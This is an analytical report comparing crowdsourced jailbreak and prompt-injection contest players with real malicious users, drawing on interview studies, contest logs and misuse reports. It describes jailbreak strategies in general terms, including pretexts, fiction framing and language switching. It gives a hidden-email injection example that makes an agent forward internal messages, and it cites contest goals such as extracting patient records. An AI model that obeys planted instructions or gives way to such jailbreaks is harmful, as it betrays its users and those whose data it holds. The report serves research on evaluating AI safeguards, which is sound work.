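# Whether crowdsourced jailbreak players resemble real malicious users

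## Background: two groups of people who attack AI models

Crowdsourced jailbreaking means inviting members of the public to attack an artificial intelligence (AI) model, usually for prizes, and recording which attacks work. Thousands of people have taken part. The targets are mostly large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models answer typed requests with text, and increasingly they also work as agents that send email, edit code or operate a web browser for a user. Malicious users attack the same models. They include fraudsters, malware writers, hackers paid by governments and, occasionally, people planning violence. AI companies and governments use the results of crowdsourced attacks as evidence of how well a model would resist malicious users. That inference holds only if the two groups are alike in relevant ways, which is not obvious.

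### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and red teaming

AI companies try to prevent harmful use with *safeguards*. They train models to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, monitor accounts, and ban users they catch misusing the model. A *jailbreak* is one or more inputs that get a model to do what its safety rules forbid. Some jailbreaks use a *pretext*, a false reason that makes a harmful request look legitimate. Others disguise the form of the request or present it as fiction. Many jailbreaks work on only one request, so a *universal jailbreak*, which works on nearly all forbidden requests, is much more serious.

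*Prompt injection* means hiding instructions in text that a model will read, so that the model acts against its own user or operator. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives an example in which an attacker sends an email with hidden instructions for the recipient's AI agent to forward a month of internal messages to an outside address. When the user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as though the user had asked it to. The user is the victim here, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

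*Red teaming* is attacking a system with its owner's consent, to find weaknesses before an enemy does. The term comes from military war games, in which a red team plays the enemy. In AI, it now covers everything from the work of salaried specialists to public events. These include prize contests with leaderboards, *capture-the-flag* contests (CTFs), in which participants break into practice systems to find a hidden token, and *bug bounties*, which are standing offers to pay outsiders who report security flaws. In this report, a *player* is anyone who takes part in one of these.

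The tasks can be harmless. In HackAPrompt, a global contest that Inie, Stray and Derczynski discuss in *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), players nearly always had to get a model to print "I have been PWNED", hacker slang for having lost. Across ten levels, the organisers varied the input filters, the instructions around the player's text and the exact output they wanted. They wanted to see how players override instructions that the model ought to follow.

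The other group is *malicious users*, people who use a model to harm others or profit from crime. Security professionals call the person or group behind such activity a *threat actor*. Most of what the public knows about them comes from *misuse reports*, in which an AI company or security firm describes malicious use that it found or stopped. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is a typical example. It presents case studies from operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, covering seven areas of harm, including surveillance, scams and fraud, and biological misuse.

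### Why it matters whom the players stand for

People rely on the results of AI attack contests. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it reported the model's score on a benchmark that Gray Swan, a company that runs these contests, had built from its players' attacks. Gray Swan picked 1,804 attacks that had transferred well from one model to another and tried them on the new one. The probability that an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for the strongest model from any other company. In both figures, "an attacker" means a draw from these old attacks by contest players.

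The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, helped analyse the contest behind that benchmark. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that human players give a better measure than fixed tests of how defences will hold up against "real-world adversaries", because players adapt while fixed tests go stale. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale*, a page for prospective customers, offers contest findings as material to "cite in system cards, safety reports, and regulatory submissions". OpenAI compared human players with GPT-Red, a system it built to attack other models, and reported that GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios in a copy of the Gray Swan contest, against 13% for the players.

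None of these figures is an estimate of risk. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) defines a hazard as a kind of harm, such as violent crime, and an attack as the mechanism that brings out the hazardous behaviour, such as role-play. Risk combines the likelihood of the harmful outcome with its severity. A contest tests attacks. Estimating risk also requires knowing who will try the attack outside the contest, how often, and what they will be able to do with the answer.

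### Two opposing claims

Contest organisers tend to present their players as good stand-ins for real malicious users. In *Presenting the Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024* (2024), Gray Swan invited the public to break as many models as possible, as fast as possible, for a share of $40,000, and said the event would closely mimic real-life settings. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), on a later contest sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies, similarly describes the target agents' simulated tools as "mirroring real-world deployments".

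Both of those claims are about the setting, which can be realistic even if the players don't resemble real attackers. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) goes further. It analyses a ten-day CTF that HackerOne, a bug bounty company, held with the training platform Hack The Box in September 2025. In one type of challenge, players had to trick an AI into giving a support ticket a higher priority. The paper claims to show "how adversaries actually probe and break AI systems", and it closes by likening the players to real-world attackers. Its evidence is the contest platform's log of who opened and who solved each challenge, which is good evidence about players but includes no known criminals to compare them with.

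Inie and colleagues, who interviewed 28 people active in the early jailbreaking scene, make the opposite claim. They define the activity as "limit-seeking, non-malicious" and manual, and they say outright that red teaming is non-malicious by nature. Part of their support is that all the interviewees said they had no interest in doing harm or breaking the law, though they concede that people would be unlikely to confess to a crime in an interview. The rest comes from their definition. They studied people who share their jailbreaks openly, and they hold that a practice people keep to themselves is not red teaming. This excludes a fraudster who works out a jailbreak and tells nobody, so interviews with people who fit the definition could not have found him.

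A person can carry out a jailbreak or a prompt injection with or without malice. This is why both sides of the debate over whether players resemble malicious users can be right. A hobbyist and a fraudster may type much the same words, and a filter that misses one will then miss the other. In that case, the players' good intentions don't weaken the evidence from their attacks. That evidence is weaker if motive also changes what people ask for, how long they keep trying, or what they count as success.

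*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which reports on the contest that CAISI helped to analyse, is more cautious than the advertising. Players could read the whole conversation before planting an instruction in it, and they knew the exact action they had to trigger. An outside attacker would have to find these things out first. The paper therefore describes its results as an "upper bound on single-turn agent vulnerability", and says that they do not measure how often attacks happen in the world. That reasoning accounts for what attackers know, but not for how skilled or patient they are. The headline success rates divide successes by all attempts, from beginners and experts together, so a patient expert could well do better than the average.

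### Motive, skill, patience and goal

Attackers can differ in four ways that are easy to confuse. Two of these are *motive*, which is why a person attacks the model, and *goal*, which is what they want to get out of it. A contest player and a fraudster may both be motivated by money, but the player's goal is a transcript that a judge accepts, while the fraudster's is a message that a bank customer will believe. The player is finished once the judge accepts the transcript, but the fraudster still has most of the job to do after the model answers. Players' motives also vary. Many of the people that Inie and colleagues interviewed mentioned curiosity or play, and some mentioned a benefit to society. Gray Swan's 2024 winners could expect cash and priority for jobs and internships.

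An attacker's skill includes both the ability to get a model to comply and the ability to carry out the harm afterward. Someone who excels at jailbreaking may know no chemistry, and a competent chemist may give up at the first refusal. Contest scores mostly reflect the ability to get a model to comply, and even that ability is hard to infer from the label "red teamer". *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and the rest automated, and found that participants ranged from laypeople with no required expertise to licensed professionals and security practitioners.

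*Patience* is how much time and how many attempts a person will spend before giving up or going elsewhere. In the same review, time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Malicious users have no deadline, so in principle they can outlast any contest. But they can also respond to a refusal by turning to another company's product, a search engine or a human accomplice, whereas a player who abandons the target gives up the prize. It is hard to say in advance whether malicious users will be more patient than players, and the answer may differ between a bored scammer and a state agency.

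Organisers write the players' goals, whereas malicious users choose their own targets. To test how much this matters, Feffer and colleagues took the instructions from five real red-teaming exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. They had an AI attacker produce 100 attacks from each version and ran them all against five models, 22,500 attacks in total, with everything except the instructions held constant. Instructions that named the harm very broadly or very precisely had higher success rates than those in between. Examples of harm went with more successes, and explicit definitions of harm with fewer. Because the attackers were programs, the size of the effect in people remains uncertain. Whatever its size, Feffer and colleagues argue, instructions limit what an exercise can find, and a harm that no organiser listed will probably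 not turn up. Inie and colleagues had raised a similar worry about HackAPrompt, where one odd target sentence may have shaped everybody's tactics.

### Who gets into the record

A *selection effect* is a distortion caused by observing only some members of a group. Selection effects apply to both crowdsourced jailbreak players and real malicious users, but in different ways.

Players are volunteers who have heard of the contest, have time to spare and are willing to let a company store everything they type, which someone planning a crime has some reason to avoid. The contest then records nearly everything they do, so Dziemian and colleagues could count failed attempts as well as successful ones. Analysts can still leave some players out of their statistics. In the HackerOne contest, 98% of "active" players solved the introductory challenge, but Bozdemir and colleagues counted players as active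 only if they had solved at least one challenge. Among everyone who had registered, the figure was 42%.

Researchers can observe malicious users only when someone catches them or when they carelessly leave evidence behind. Anthropic's largest published sample consists of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse, drawn from those its automated safeguards and investigators had detected. The sample includes only the accounts banned that year that had enough detail for a thorough assessment.

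Bans can give a misleading picture of who misuses a model. Suppose that 900 clumsy people and 100 careful ones misuse a model, and that the company catches half of the clumsy users and one in twenty of the careful ones. It will ban 450 clumsy users and 5 careful ones. Careful users make up 10% of the real population but about 1% of the banned one, so anyone who treated the banned users as representative would conclude that almost all malicious users are clumsy. Published case studies could distort the picture in the other direction, because companies choose which cases to write up and presumably prefer an elaborate state-backed operation to another crude phishing email.

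A contest log includes failed attempts, so a researcher can divide successes by attempts to get an *attack success rate*. Researchers can't calculate this rate from misuse reports, because nobody knows how many people with criminal aims gave up after a model refused to help, or how many asked under a pretext so ordinary that no filter noticed.

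## Hobbyists interviewed in the first months of ChatGPT

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people began posting screenshots in which the chatbot broke its own rules. To find out what drove them, Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, when companies had hardly any formal red teams for language models. Most of the participants were attacking models in their own time, so the study is mainly about hobbyists.

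### How the researchers found and interviewed people

The researchers first contacted the people who were most active in discussing and demonstrating jailbreaks online, mainly on Slack, Discord and Twitter. At the end of each interview they asked who else to interview (snowball sampling). The scene was small, and one participant guessed that at most a dozen people were active on Twitter. The researchers thought 28 interviews were enough because by then new ones added little to their categories.

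The interviewees were not typical chatbot users. Eight of the 28 had doctorates. Their employers included Microsoft, Google, the AI company Scale AI and several universities, and their jobs included professor, machine learning engineer and penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their systems). The group also included an artist, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Twenty-four gave their gender as male. The researchers had approached twelve people who were not men, and only four agreed to talk.

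The researchers interviewed participants by video call, for just under an hour on average, and told them the aims of the study only at the end. The first interview went better with concrete examples to discuss, so the researchers began asking participants to share their screens and attack a model live.

The analysis used *grounded theory*, a method for building a theory from interviews instead of testing an existing one. Researchers tag passages, group the tags, and look for a central category that connects the groups. Two of the authors tagged three interviews together, then invited one of those three interviewees to join them as a coder because they valued his knowledge of some of the social questions. The three coders divided up ten more interviews and tagged another two jointly, and the first author tagged the last 13 alone. They ended up with 265 tags on more than 2,000 passages and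 grouped the tags into 16 categories.

An insider can catch things that outsiders miss, but the insider here was helping to judge a community he belonged to, and 23 of the 28 interviews had only one reader. That matters little for a list of techniques, which other people can check, but more for a judgment about the community's intentions.

### Twelve strategies and 35 techniques

Inie and colleagues sorted what they heard into 12 strategies, made up of 35 techniques (one of which they list under two strategies). The strategies fall into five families:

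- Three change the language of a request, for example by putting it into code or altering its tone. One of these is prompt injection, which the researchers use in a wider sense than usual, for input that overrides the instructions a developer gave the model.
- Two are rhetorical. Attackers persuade the model as they might persuade a person, or ask naive-sounding questions that bring out prejudice.
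- Two describe an imaginary setting where different rules apply.
- Three borrow existing genres, stories or characters.
- Two exploit the way models work, for example by asking again until the answer changes.

Nothing on this list requires good intentions, and most of it requires no knowledge of computing. Inie told Dolan (2025), in *LLM red teamers*, that anyone with a computer and a decent command of written language could hack any large language model. That was easy to believe in early 2023. One participant could not think of a time when he and his colleagues had failed to make a model misbehave.

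Many of the techniques had stopped working on the most popular models by the time the study came out. Inie and colleagues think this is partly because the community shares its methods openly, which helps developers block them. Developers have less information about methods that malicious users keep to themselves, so private jailbreaks may well last longer than public ones. In Dolan's article, Inie argues that exact wordings go out of date quickly while the strategies behind them survive. Categories that other researchers developed later, often from different material, largely overlap with the study's own, which gives this view some support.

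### Fun, curiosity and worry

The study reports quantities in words instead of exact counts. "Most" means more than 14 of the 28 participants, "many" or "several" means 7 to 13, "some" means 4 to 6, and "few" means 2 or 3. Most participants attacked models for fun. Curiosity was also a common motive, and one participant described wondering whether a model would do some odd thing and then spending an hour or two finding out. Many also worried about harm. One of them wanted the public to see that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not have these systems under control.

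Money and reputation played a part too. Some participants worked on professional red teams or did research in the area. One said he wanted somebody to hire him to do this, and another had reached about 100,000 people with a single tweet. Dolan introduces the participants as people who act "not for profit or malice", which oversimplifies what the study found.

The hobbyists' goals often sounded criminal. Some described a game of getting a model to provide something forbidden, such as a drug recipe, ideas for crimes, ways to evade tax or instructions for raising the dead. But according to Inie and colleagues, hobbyists are often just trying to make the model obey. A hobbyist can therefore win by extracting a wrong recipe that would be useless to a drug maker.

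Hobbyists can also be more flexible than fraudsters about what they want. One participant asked for a fight between two fictional characters and ended up with a story in which they talked about their feelings and hugged. He found it more entertaining than the fight would have been.

Most participants outside the professional red teams estimated that they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack, and occasionally a whole day if they planned to write about it. They could stop whenever they got bored, so their estimates are a poor guide to how long someone would keep trying if they needed the model's answer to commit a large theft.

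### Testing the claim that they meant no harm

Inie and colleagues define the activity by five features:

1. It is *limit-seeking*: people try to get a model to do things its creators did not want.
2. It is *non-malicious*.
3. It is *manual*: people write the attacks themselves, and the study leaves out automated ones.
4. It is a *team effort*: people who may never have met adapt each other's prompts, and they are careful not to take credit for ideas that came from others.
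5. It involves an *alchemist mindset*, a willingness to mix things and see what happens without knowing why.

The researchers could check much of this against what people posted and what they did on a shared screen. They had only the participants' word about intent, and they concede that participants were unlikely to confess to malicious aims. The promise of anonymity probably did not solve the problem. One participant talked about subjugating AIs, then asked later in the same interview not to have his name attached to the remark, and someone with that worry would be unlikely to mention fraud.

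They also argue from the term *red teaming* that the activity is non-malicious by nature, since a red team is on the defenders' side.

Few participants called their activity red teaming. When the researchers asked for a name, six people said prompt engineering, four said red teaming and two said jailbreaking, while others offered terms such as scrying and spellcasting. The researchers chose "red teaming" partly because the activity they had seen was non-malicious. They then used the meaning of the term to explain why the activity must be non-malicious, which is circular. Red teaming in the ordinary sense also requires the consent of the system's owner, which their definition leaves out.

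The finding may still be right about these 28 people, but it is much harder to extend to anyone else. People tend to recommend those they know and think well of, so referrals were unlikely to lead to someone who kept his jailbreaks to himself. Later interviews turned up little that was new, but that only shows that the researchers had heard most of what this circle had to say.

Even if the 28 interviewees had been a random sample of everyone who jailbreaks models, and all had told the truth, finding no malicious users among them would have ruled out only a malicious share above roughly 10%, with the usual 95% confidence. If one jailbreaker in ten were malicious, the chance of drawing none in 28 would be 0.9²⁸, or about 5%.

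Inie and colleagues say that their method is for discovering how people do something, not for statistical prediction, and that a single unusual case can be as interesting as the average. The interviews are therefore good evidence that skilled people attack models for fun, but almost no evidence about how many others have worse reasons.

Harmless motives can also lead to harmful results. One participant described a website that generated illustrated stories for children. He did not attack it himself, but he explained how an attack would work to the person who had shown him the site. That person tried it, and the site began producing pictures of people being beheaded.

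### What later surveys and portraits add

An anonymous survey avoids some of these problems because it does not depend on participants being well known or willing to appear on a video call. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a June and July 2024 survey of 906 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a week. Of these, 351 said a chatbot had refused a request, and 231 of those, about a quarter of the whole sample, said they had tried to get the answer anyway. Those who tried included 168 men and 60 women, a wider gap than in the sample as a whole.

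Their reasons split almost evenly, with 121 people wanting entertainment, 129 testing the chatbot's limits and 120 wanting specific information. Respondents could give more than one reason. The first two reasons match the interviews. The third group might include malicious users, since someone who wants the information may intend to use it. But the questionnaire did not offer a criminal purpose as an answer, so a fraudster would probably have picked the third reason, as would people who thought the refusal was silly. In the free-text answers, one person was writing a book with a gory scene, and another said the chatbot had misunderstood an innocent request.

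Grosse and Ebert suggest that "exploring a new technology" might describe most of this behaviour better than "jailbreaking". That seems fair, although they warn that even anonymous self-reports can be inaccurate.

The scene has also grown far beyond a dozen people on Twitter. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites a count of 131 jailbreak communities on platforms such as Reddit and Discord. Some of the activity is now commercial. In IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, Ryan Aliapoulios of Open Measures, a threat intelligence company, says that jailbreaking used to be a niche interest and now has a division of labour across platforms. He says people discover methods on 4chan and develop them together on Discord, and threat actors sell on Telegram. Inie and colleagues recruited on Slack, Discord and Twitter, where people swap ideas,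 so they could easily have missed the sellers.

Journalists have since profiled a few prominent jailbreakers by name. *Ποιοι είναι οι AI jailbreakers* ("Who are the AI jailbreakers", 2026), an article in the Greek newspaper To Vima, draws on Valen Tagliabue's interview with the Guardian. Tagliabue won the HackAPrompt contest and spent much of 2025 working with Anthropic to explore Claude's limits. Some days he tries to extract personal data from a medical chatbot, but he now spends a growing share of his time on more abstract research, including how models work internally.

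The same article describes David McCarthy, a 34-year-old in San José, California, who runs a group of nearly 9,000 jailbreakers. He spends most of his time in his apartment trying to break models from Google, Meta, xAI and OpenAI. He calls it a constant obsession and says he loves it. Most hobbyists in 2023 gave an afternoon as their upper limit, but he spends far longer, so fun alone can keep at least some people going for a very long time.

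McCarthy's enthusiasm fits what Inie and colleagues heard. But their method was likely to find people like him, who are well connected and happy to talk about what they do. He can't vouch for the motives of the nearly 9,000 others in the group, any of whom can read the techniques it shares.

A more political motive appears in Latent Space's podcast episode *Jailbreaking AGI*, which features a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator, who helps lead BT6, a collective of 28 hackers. The programme notes describe the group as obsessed with "radical transparency" and its leaders as refusing to "lobotomize" models for the sake of safety. People with that outlook see the safeguards themselves as part of the problem. The producers disguised the guests' voices for security reasons, so people who are open about their methods may still hide who they are. Pliny also turned down a challenge from Anthropic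 to break its defences, so the challenge doesn't show how far he would have got.

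## Prize contests: who enters, what they are asked to do and who succeeds

By the summer of 2023, attacking chatbots had spread beyond a few enthusiasts on Twitter, and organisers had begun to run contests that drew hundreds or thousands of people. The hobbyists whom Inie and colleagues interviewed chose their own targets and judged whether their attacks had worked. In a contest the organisers decide both, and they do so differently each time, so success in one contest can mean something quite different from success in another.

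### Fifty minutes each at DEF CON

In August 2023, about 2,200 people at DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas, each had 50 minutes to attack chatbots from nine AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. The reporter for CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* met a leader of an arts nonprofit from Tulsa, two doctoral students, a security consultant who had come with his son, and an 11-year-old who thought he had broken about seven models.

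Hacking experience helped less than expected. Angry Weasel, a security researcher who had 20 years of experience in capture-the-flag contests, said he usually got through such events easily but had struggled with this one. A former software engineer found that fooling a model was more like a con than a hack. Fraudsters are good at cons, so trained hackers would not necessarily have resembled real criminals more closely than the actual contestants did.

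The organisers wrote a list of challenges, from geographic misinformation (for beginners) to inconsistencies between languages (for experts). Players picked from the list, submitted any output they thought counted, and collected points on a leaderboard. A criminal might want some of the things on the list, such as stored credit card numbers, but others have no obvious criminal use. For example, players could score by getting a model to claim that it was sentient, and the 11-year-old got detailed directions to a volcano that does not exist.

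The judges did not always agree on what counted as a success. One challenge was to get a model to generate a claim that some group of people was less valuable than another, and a player got a model to output that doctors had more value than other professions. Some judges thought this was only about a profession. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the organisers, thought it did rank people, because who gets to be a doctor is not random.

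If every player used one full slot, the event produced about 1,800 hours of attacks, but no player spent more than 50 minutes attacking. Attacks that take a second evening to work out were therefore unlikely to appear. CyberScoop doesn't break down the scores, so we can't tell how much of the success came from a few good players.

The organisers ran a second event in 2024, with cash bounties. The winner of its prize for best single submission wrote about it for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The winner's first entry, which earned a bounty, was an ordinary jailbreak that switched languages to get the model to answer a question about a biological attack. The next day the organisers added a harder tier that called for hundreds of samples. They also began requiring entries in English, because the judges had trouble grading Japanese and Korean.

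After talking to an organiser, the player concluded that the real target was the *model card*, the document in which developers describe a model's strengths and weaknesses. The winning entry showed that the model would give legal advice and summarise laws that did not exist. The player submitted eight prompts, then wrote 12 more after the judges said a top bounty needed 20.

The entry about a biological attack earned less than the one about imaginary legislation. That was reasonable for a contest about model cards, but a malicious user would rank them in the opposite order. The English-only rule also barred prompts in other languages, which anyone outside the contest can still use.

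### A month of attacks on 22 agents

The largest of these contests ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Gray Swan organised it, with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) as main sponsor. The 22 models acted as agents with simulated tools, and nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get them to do 44 forbidden things. About 62,000 attempts succeeded.

Gray Swan wrote each of the 44 goals in detail, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reproduces several. In one, the agent was a medical clerk, and the player had to extract another patient's records, which a blackmailer might well want. In another, the agent sold insulin under a legal cap of $35 a vial, and the player had to get it to sell at least 1,250 vials at $350 or more. This is a reasonable test of whether an agent will break the law for profit, but it is hard to think of a criminal who would attempt it, since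 the agent deals with buyers and no buyer wants to pay ten times the legal price.

The official rules of Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* barred automated tools, so players had to write every attack by hand. They were not allowed to find out which company's model they were attacking. The model itself had to produce most of the harmful content. Automated judges gave an instant verdict, and a player who disagreed could appeal to human experts at UK AISI and its American counterpart. The organisers later put the winning attacks through a stricter automated judge before building a benchmark from them, so some of the 62,000 successes may have been judged rather generously.

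The success rate depends on the denominator. Gray Swan (2025) divided successes by chats and got rates from 1.5% for the most resistant model, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to 6.5% for the least resistant, a Llama model. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* calculates the rate per user session instead, and reports 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent and 27.1% for instructions hidden in data that the agent read. Players got every model to misbehave in each of the 44 ways.

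Little is known about the players' backgrounds. Gray Swan's terms for its contest platform, the Arena, admit only adults and exclude people in Russia, North Korea, Iran, Syria and Cuba. The first three have well-known state hacking groups, whose members could not have entered openly. In its recruiting material, Gray Swan tells newcomers that some of its best players were writers, lawyers or students with no formal training, but nobody has published a count of them.

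The top ten players, about 0.5% of the field, had 8,955 successes between them, roughly one in seven of the total if Gray Swan counted both figures in the same way. The top five all finished on exactly 924, and Gray Swan ranked them by speed. There were 44 goals and 21 models, which makes 924 combinations, so these five had probably succeeded at every goal on every model. The leaderboard therefore can't show how much further they could have gone.

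In a later Gray Swan contest, on prompt injection, Dziemian and colleagues found that the 50 most active of the 464 players accounted for about 88% of the attempts and also about 88% of the successes. If these were the same 50 people, they tried far more often than everyone else but did not succeed more often per attempt. The best players may therefore not have any special skill, though they may also have spent their time on the hardest targets.

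Individual talent does seem to matter for finding attacks that work widely. The same researchers found five templates that players could reuse across scenarios with only small changes. Four of the five each came from a single person. The most successful template worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. Whether a contest finds such an attack may depend on whether one particular person enters.

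### Eleven puzzles on a training platform

The HackerOne and Hack The Box contest of September 2025 was a more conventional capture the flag. It ran for ten days, and 504 people registered. Nine of the 11 challenges involved extracting protected data, and two involved manipulating a model's output. Solving a challenge produced a hidden token, so success did not depend on judging how harmful an answer was. Some teams solved the last challenge in a way the designers had not intended, and their solutions counted.

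Bozdemir and colleagues worked from anonymous logs, so they had no direct information about the players' jobs or experience. They suggest that the time people took to solve their first challenge reveals a strong divide between practised AI security specialists and newcomers, but most of the apparent divide comes from when people started playing, as the researchers partly acknowledge. Of the 217 active players, 68 took more than a day when timed from the start of the contest, but only 11 did when timed from the moment they first opened a challenge. On the second measure, 158 finished within an hour and the median was about 19 minutes.

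The last challenge is better evidence of a gap in skill. Players had to get round an assistant's access rules and extract private performance reviews. Of the 217 active players, 170 tried it and 74 succeeded. Among the 93 who solved fewer than ten challenges overall, 46 tried it and one succeeded.

Seventy-two players solved all 11 challenges, accounting for 792 of the contest's 1,772 solutions, or 45%. That is much less concentrated than the 88% in Gray Swan's contest, but the scoring explains at least part of the difference. Each player could have at most 11 solutions, one per challenge, so the best players could not get far ahead of good ones.

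### Typing by hand or writing a script

Gray Swan's ban on automated tools keeps its contests fair, but it excludes people who would rather write a program to attack the models. Dreadnode, a security company, allows both manual and automated attacks on Crucible, its standing platform of AI hacking puzzles. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 400 days of Crucible logs, from February 2024 to March 2025, covering 1,674 users, 30 challenges and 214,271 attempts.

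The researchers had to work out from the logs who was using a script. They began with simple rules. A session (a run of attempts with no gap longer than five minutes) counted as automated if it had more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 in any one minute. A session with ten or fewer counted as manual. They trained a classifier on these clear cases and then had two language models read the doubtful ones. Finally, they took every pairing of a user with a challenge and checked whether the user had solved it:

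| How the user attacked the challenge | Pairings | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| By hand only | about 6,300 | 47.6% |
| With a script at some point | 347 | 69.5% |
| – with scripts only | 160 | 76.9% |
| – with scripts and by hand | 187 | 63.1% |

Players used scripts in only 5.2% of the pairings. One puzzle required very fine adjustments of wording, and of the 33 people who tried it, nine succeeded, all with scripts. In another case, a script sent 614 variations of a request before a database assistant revealed its hidden table. Mulla and colleagues think a person would probably have abandoned that approach after a few dozen failures.

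The 22-percentage-point gap in success between automated and manual attempts does not measure how much writing a script improves someone's chances. The researchers point out that people tend to write scripts for challenges they can't solve quickly by hand, so the two groups were not attacking the same mix of challenges. The labelling rules also count very long sessions as automated and very short ones as manual, so someone who typed five messages and left is recorded as a manual failure. Part of the gap is therefore between people who persist and people who don't. People who can write a script may also be better at these challenges for other reasons.

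Successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated ones. This difference is also partly due to selection, because players have little reason to automate a puzzle they can solve by hand in two minutes.

The logs show the importance of persistence more clearly than contest leaderboards do. Fewer than 2% of individual attempts worked, yet users eventually solved about 49% of the challenges they took on. The median user made 18 attempts, and 41% of users never solved a challenge. The most active user made 37,698 attempts, or 18% of the platform's total.

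A more recent comparison suggests that human expertise still adds a great deal to automated jailbreaking. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, collected more than 60 published jailbreak techniques and used software to combine them. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that 1,000 random combinations produced 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, while 500 expert-guided combinations produced 385. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same numbers of attempts produced 18 and 231. Neither method found any on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

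FAR.AI put the cost of finding one universal jailbreak at about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. For the other two models, the search had cost more than $14,200 without success. A malicious user who switches to another company's model after a refusal would only have to pay the lower cost.

### What a contest provides and crime does not

Gray Swan gave its players a written goal and a document describing what the judges were looking for. A fraudster has no such guide, and may give up if the first answer that looks usable turns out to be no good.

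Players also learn at once whether they have succeeded. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, players could watch the agent respond as often as they liked before submitting an attempt for judging, and they made about four attempts per submission. Someone who hides instructions in a stranger's email usually cannot see what the agent did with them. A person who jailbreaks a chatbot does see the reply, but has no judge to check whether the chemistry in it is right.

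Players don't face arrest or lose their accounts for trying. One user could make 37,698 attempts on Crucible because Dreadnode had built the site for that purpose. At an AI company that monitors its accounts, that much traffic would stand out, and Mulla and colleagues advise companies to look for it and to limit how fast any one user can send requests. The organisers of the prompt injection contest also asked for any extra filters that companies ran around their models by default to be switched off, so their success rates are for attacks on the model alone, without some of its usual safeguards.

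A player never has to use what the model produces. At DEF CON in 2023 a security consultant got a model to output what looked like a set of Visa card numbers, which was all he had to do. A thief would still have needed to find out whether the cards were active and how to spend money on them without being caught.

### Money, reputation and shared methods

Other features of contests have counterparts in crime, most obviously money. In 2025, Gray Swan put half of its $171,800 in prize money into leaderboards that ranked players by how many different goals they achieved on different models, and a second success at the same goal on the same model earned nothing. Players also received a share for every success, worth $5 in a worked example, and a $300 bonus for being first to achieve all of a week's goals on a given model. The first 50 newcomers to succeed got $100 each.

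Most players earned nothing. Gray Swan paid 161 people, and the top ten took about $53,700, almost a third of the pool. The player in fourth place earned the most, $9,262, because the bonuses did not follow the main ranking. That is modest pay for a month's work by some of the world's best players. Criminals who expect to steal far more have a stronger reason to keep going, as do bounty hunters who can earn a large sum for a single serious flaw.

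Forbes' *This AI Startup’s Army Of 15,000 Hackers Pressure Test Claude, GPT-5* profiles one regular player, Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at the games company Blizzard Entertainment. He has entered more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year and earned $10,000, or less than $10 per challenge. He began for fun, because he had never much supported AI and enjoyed watching models fail. He later came to think the work was important because of what people were using AI to do. A person with his skills could earn more elsewhere, so money is only part of why he plays.

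Reputation may matter more to players than prize money. In 2025 the top ten were eligible for fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and UK AISI. According to Gray Swan (2025), the company had hired more than ten contractors and several full-time employees from among its players by June of that year. It also gives each player a profile with verified results to show employers. Criminals who sell jailbreaks need a reputation too, to attract buyers, but only players can eventually attach their real names to their work. That ought to draw people with good career prospects towards the contests.

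Players compete against each other, and Gray Swan forbids them to share successful attacks until 30 days after a contest ends. They therefore keep their methods to themselves for a while, as a criminal might. But the organisers see every attack and pass the successful ones on to the companies whose models failed, which can then work on blocking them.

Gray Swan also trains two of its own products on the players' data, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, a longer version of the same article in Bosnian. One is Shade, an AI agent that attacks other models, and the other is Cygnal, software that monitors a model's inputs and outputs and blocks harmful ones. Gray Swan had told players in the rules of the 2025 challenge that it did not train its defences on their attacks, so either the policy has changed or it applied only to that event.

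### Gray Swan's growth in 2026

Gray Swan's first contest, in September and October 2024, had 631 participants, who made 100,000 attempts (Gray Swan, 2024). Its agent challenge six months later had three times as many people and 18 times as many attempts. By 28 May 2026, 11 recent system cards, the documents that AI companies publish about the safety of new models, had cited Gray Swan's work (Gray Swan, 2026).

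Forbes also counted about 15,000 people on the Arena in May and called them security professionals, which does not fit the company's own account of writers and students. Gray Swan now advertises more than 23,000. Both figures count platform members, and a single contest draws far fewer people. The prompt injection contest had 464 participants, and about 50 of them did nearly all the work.

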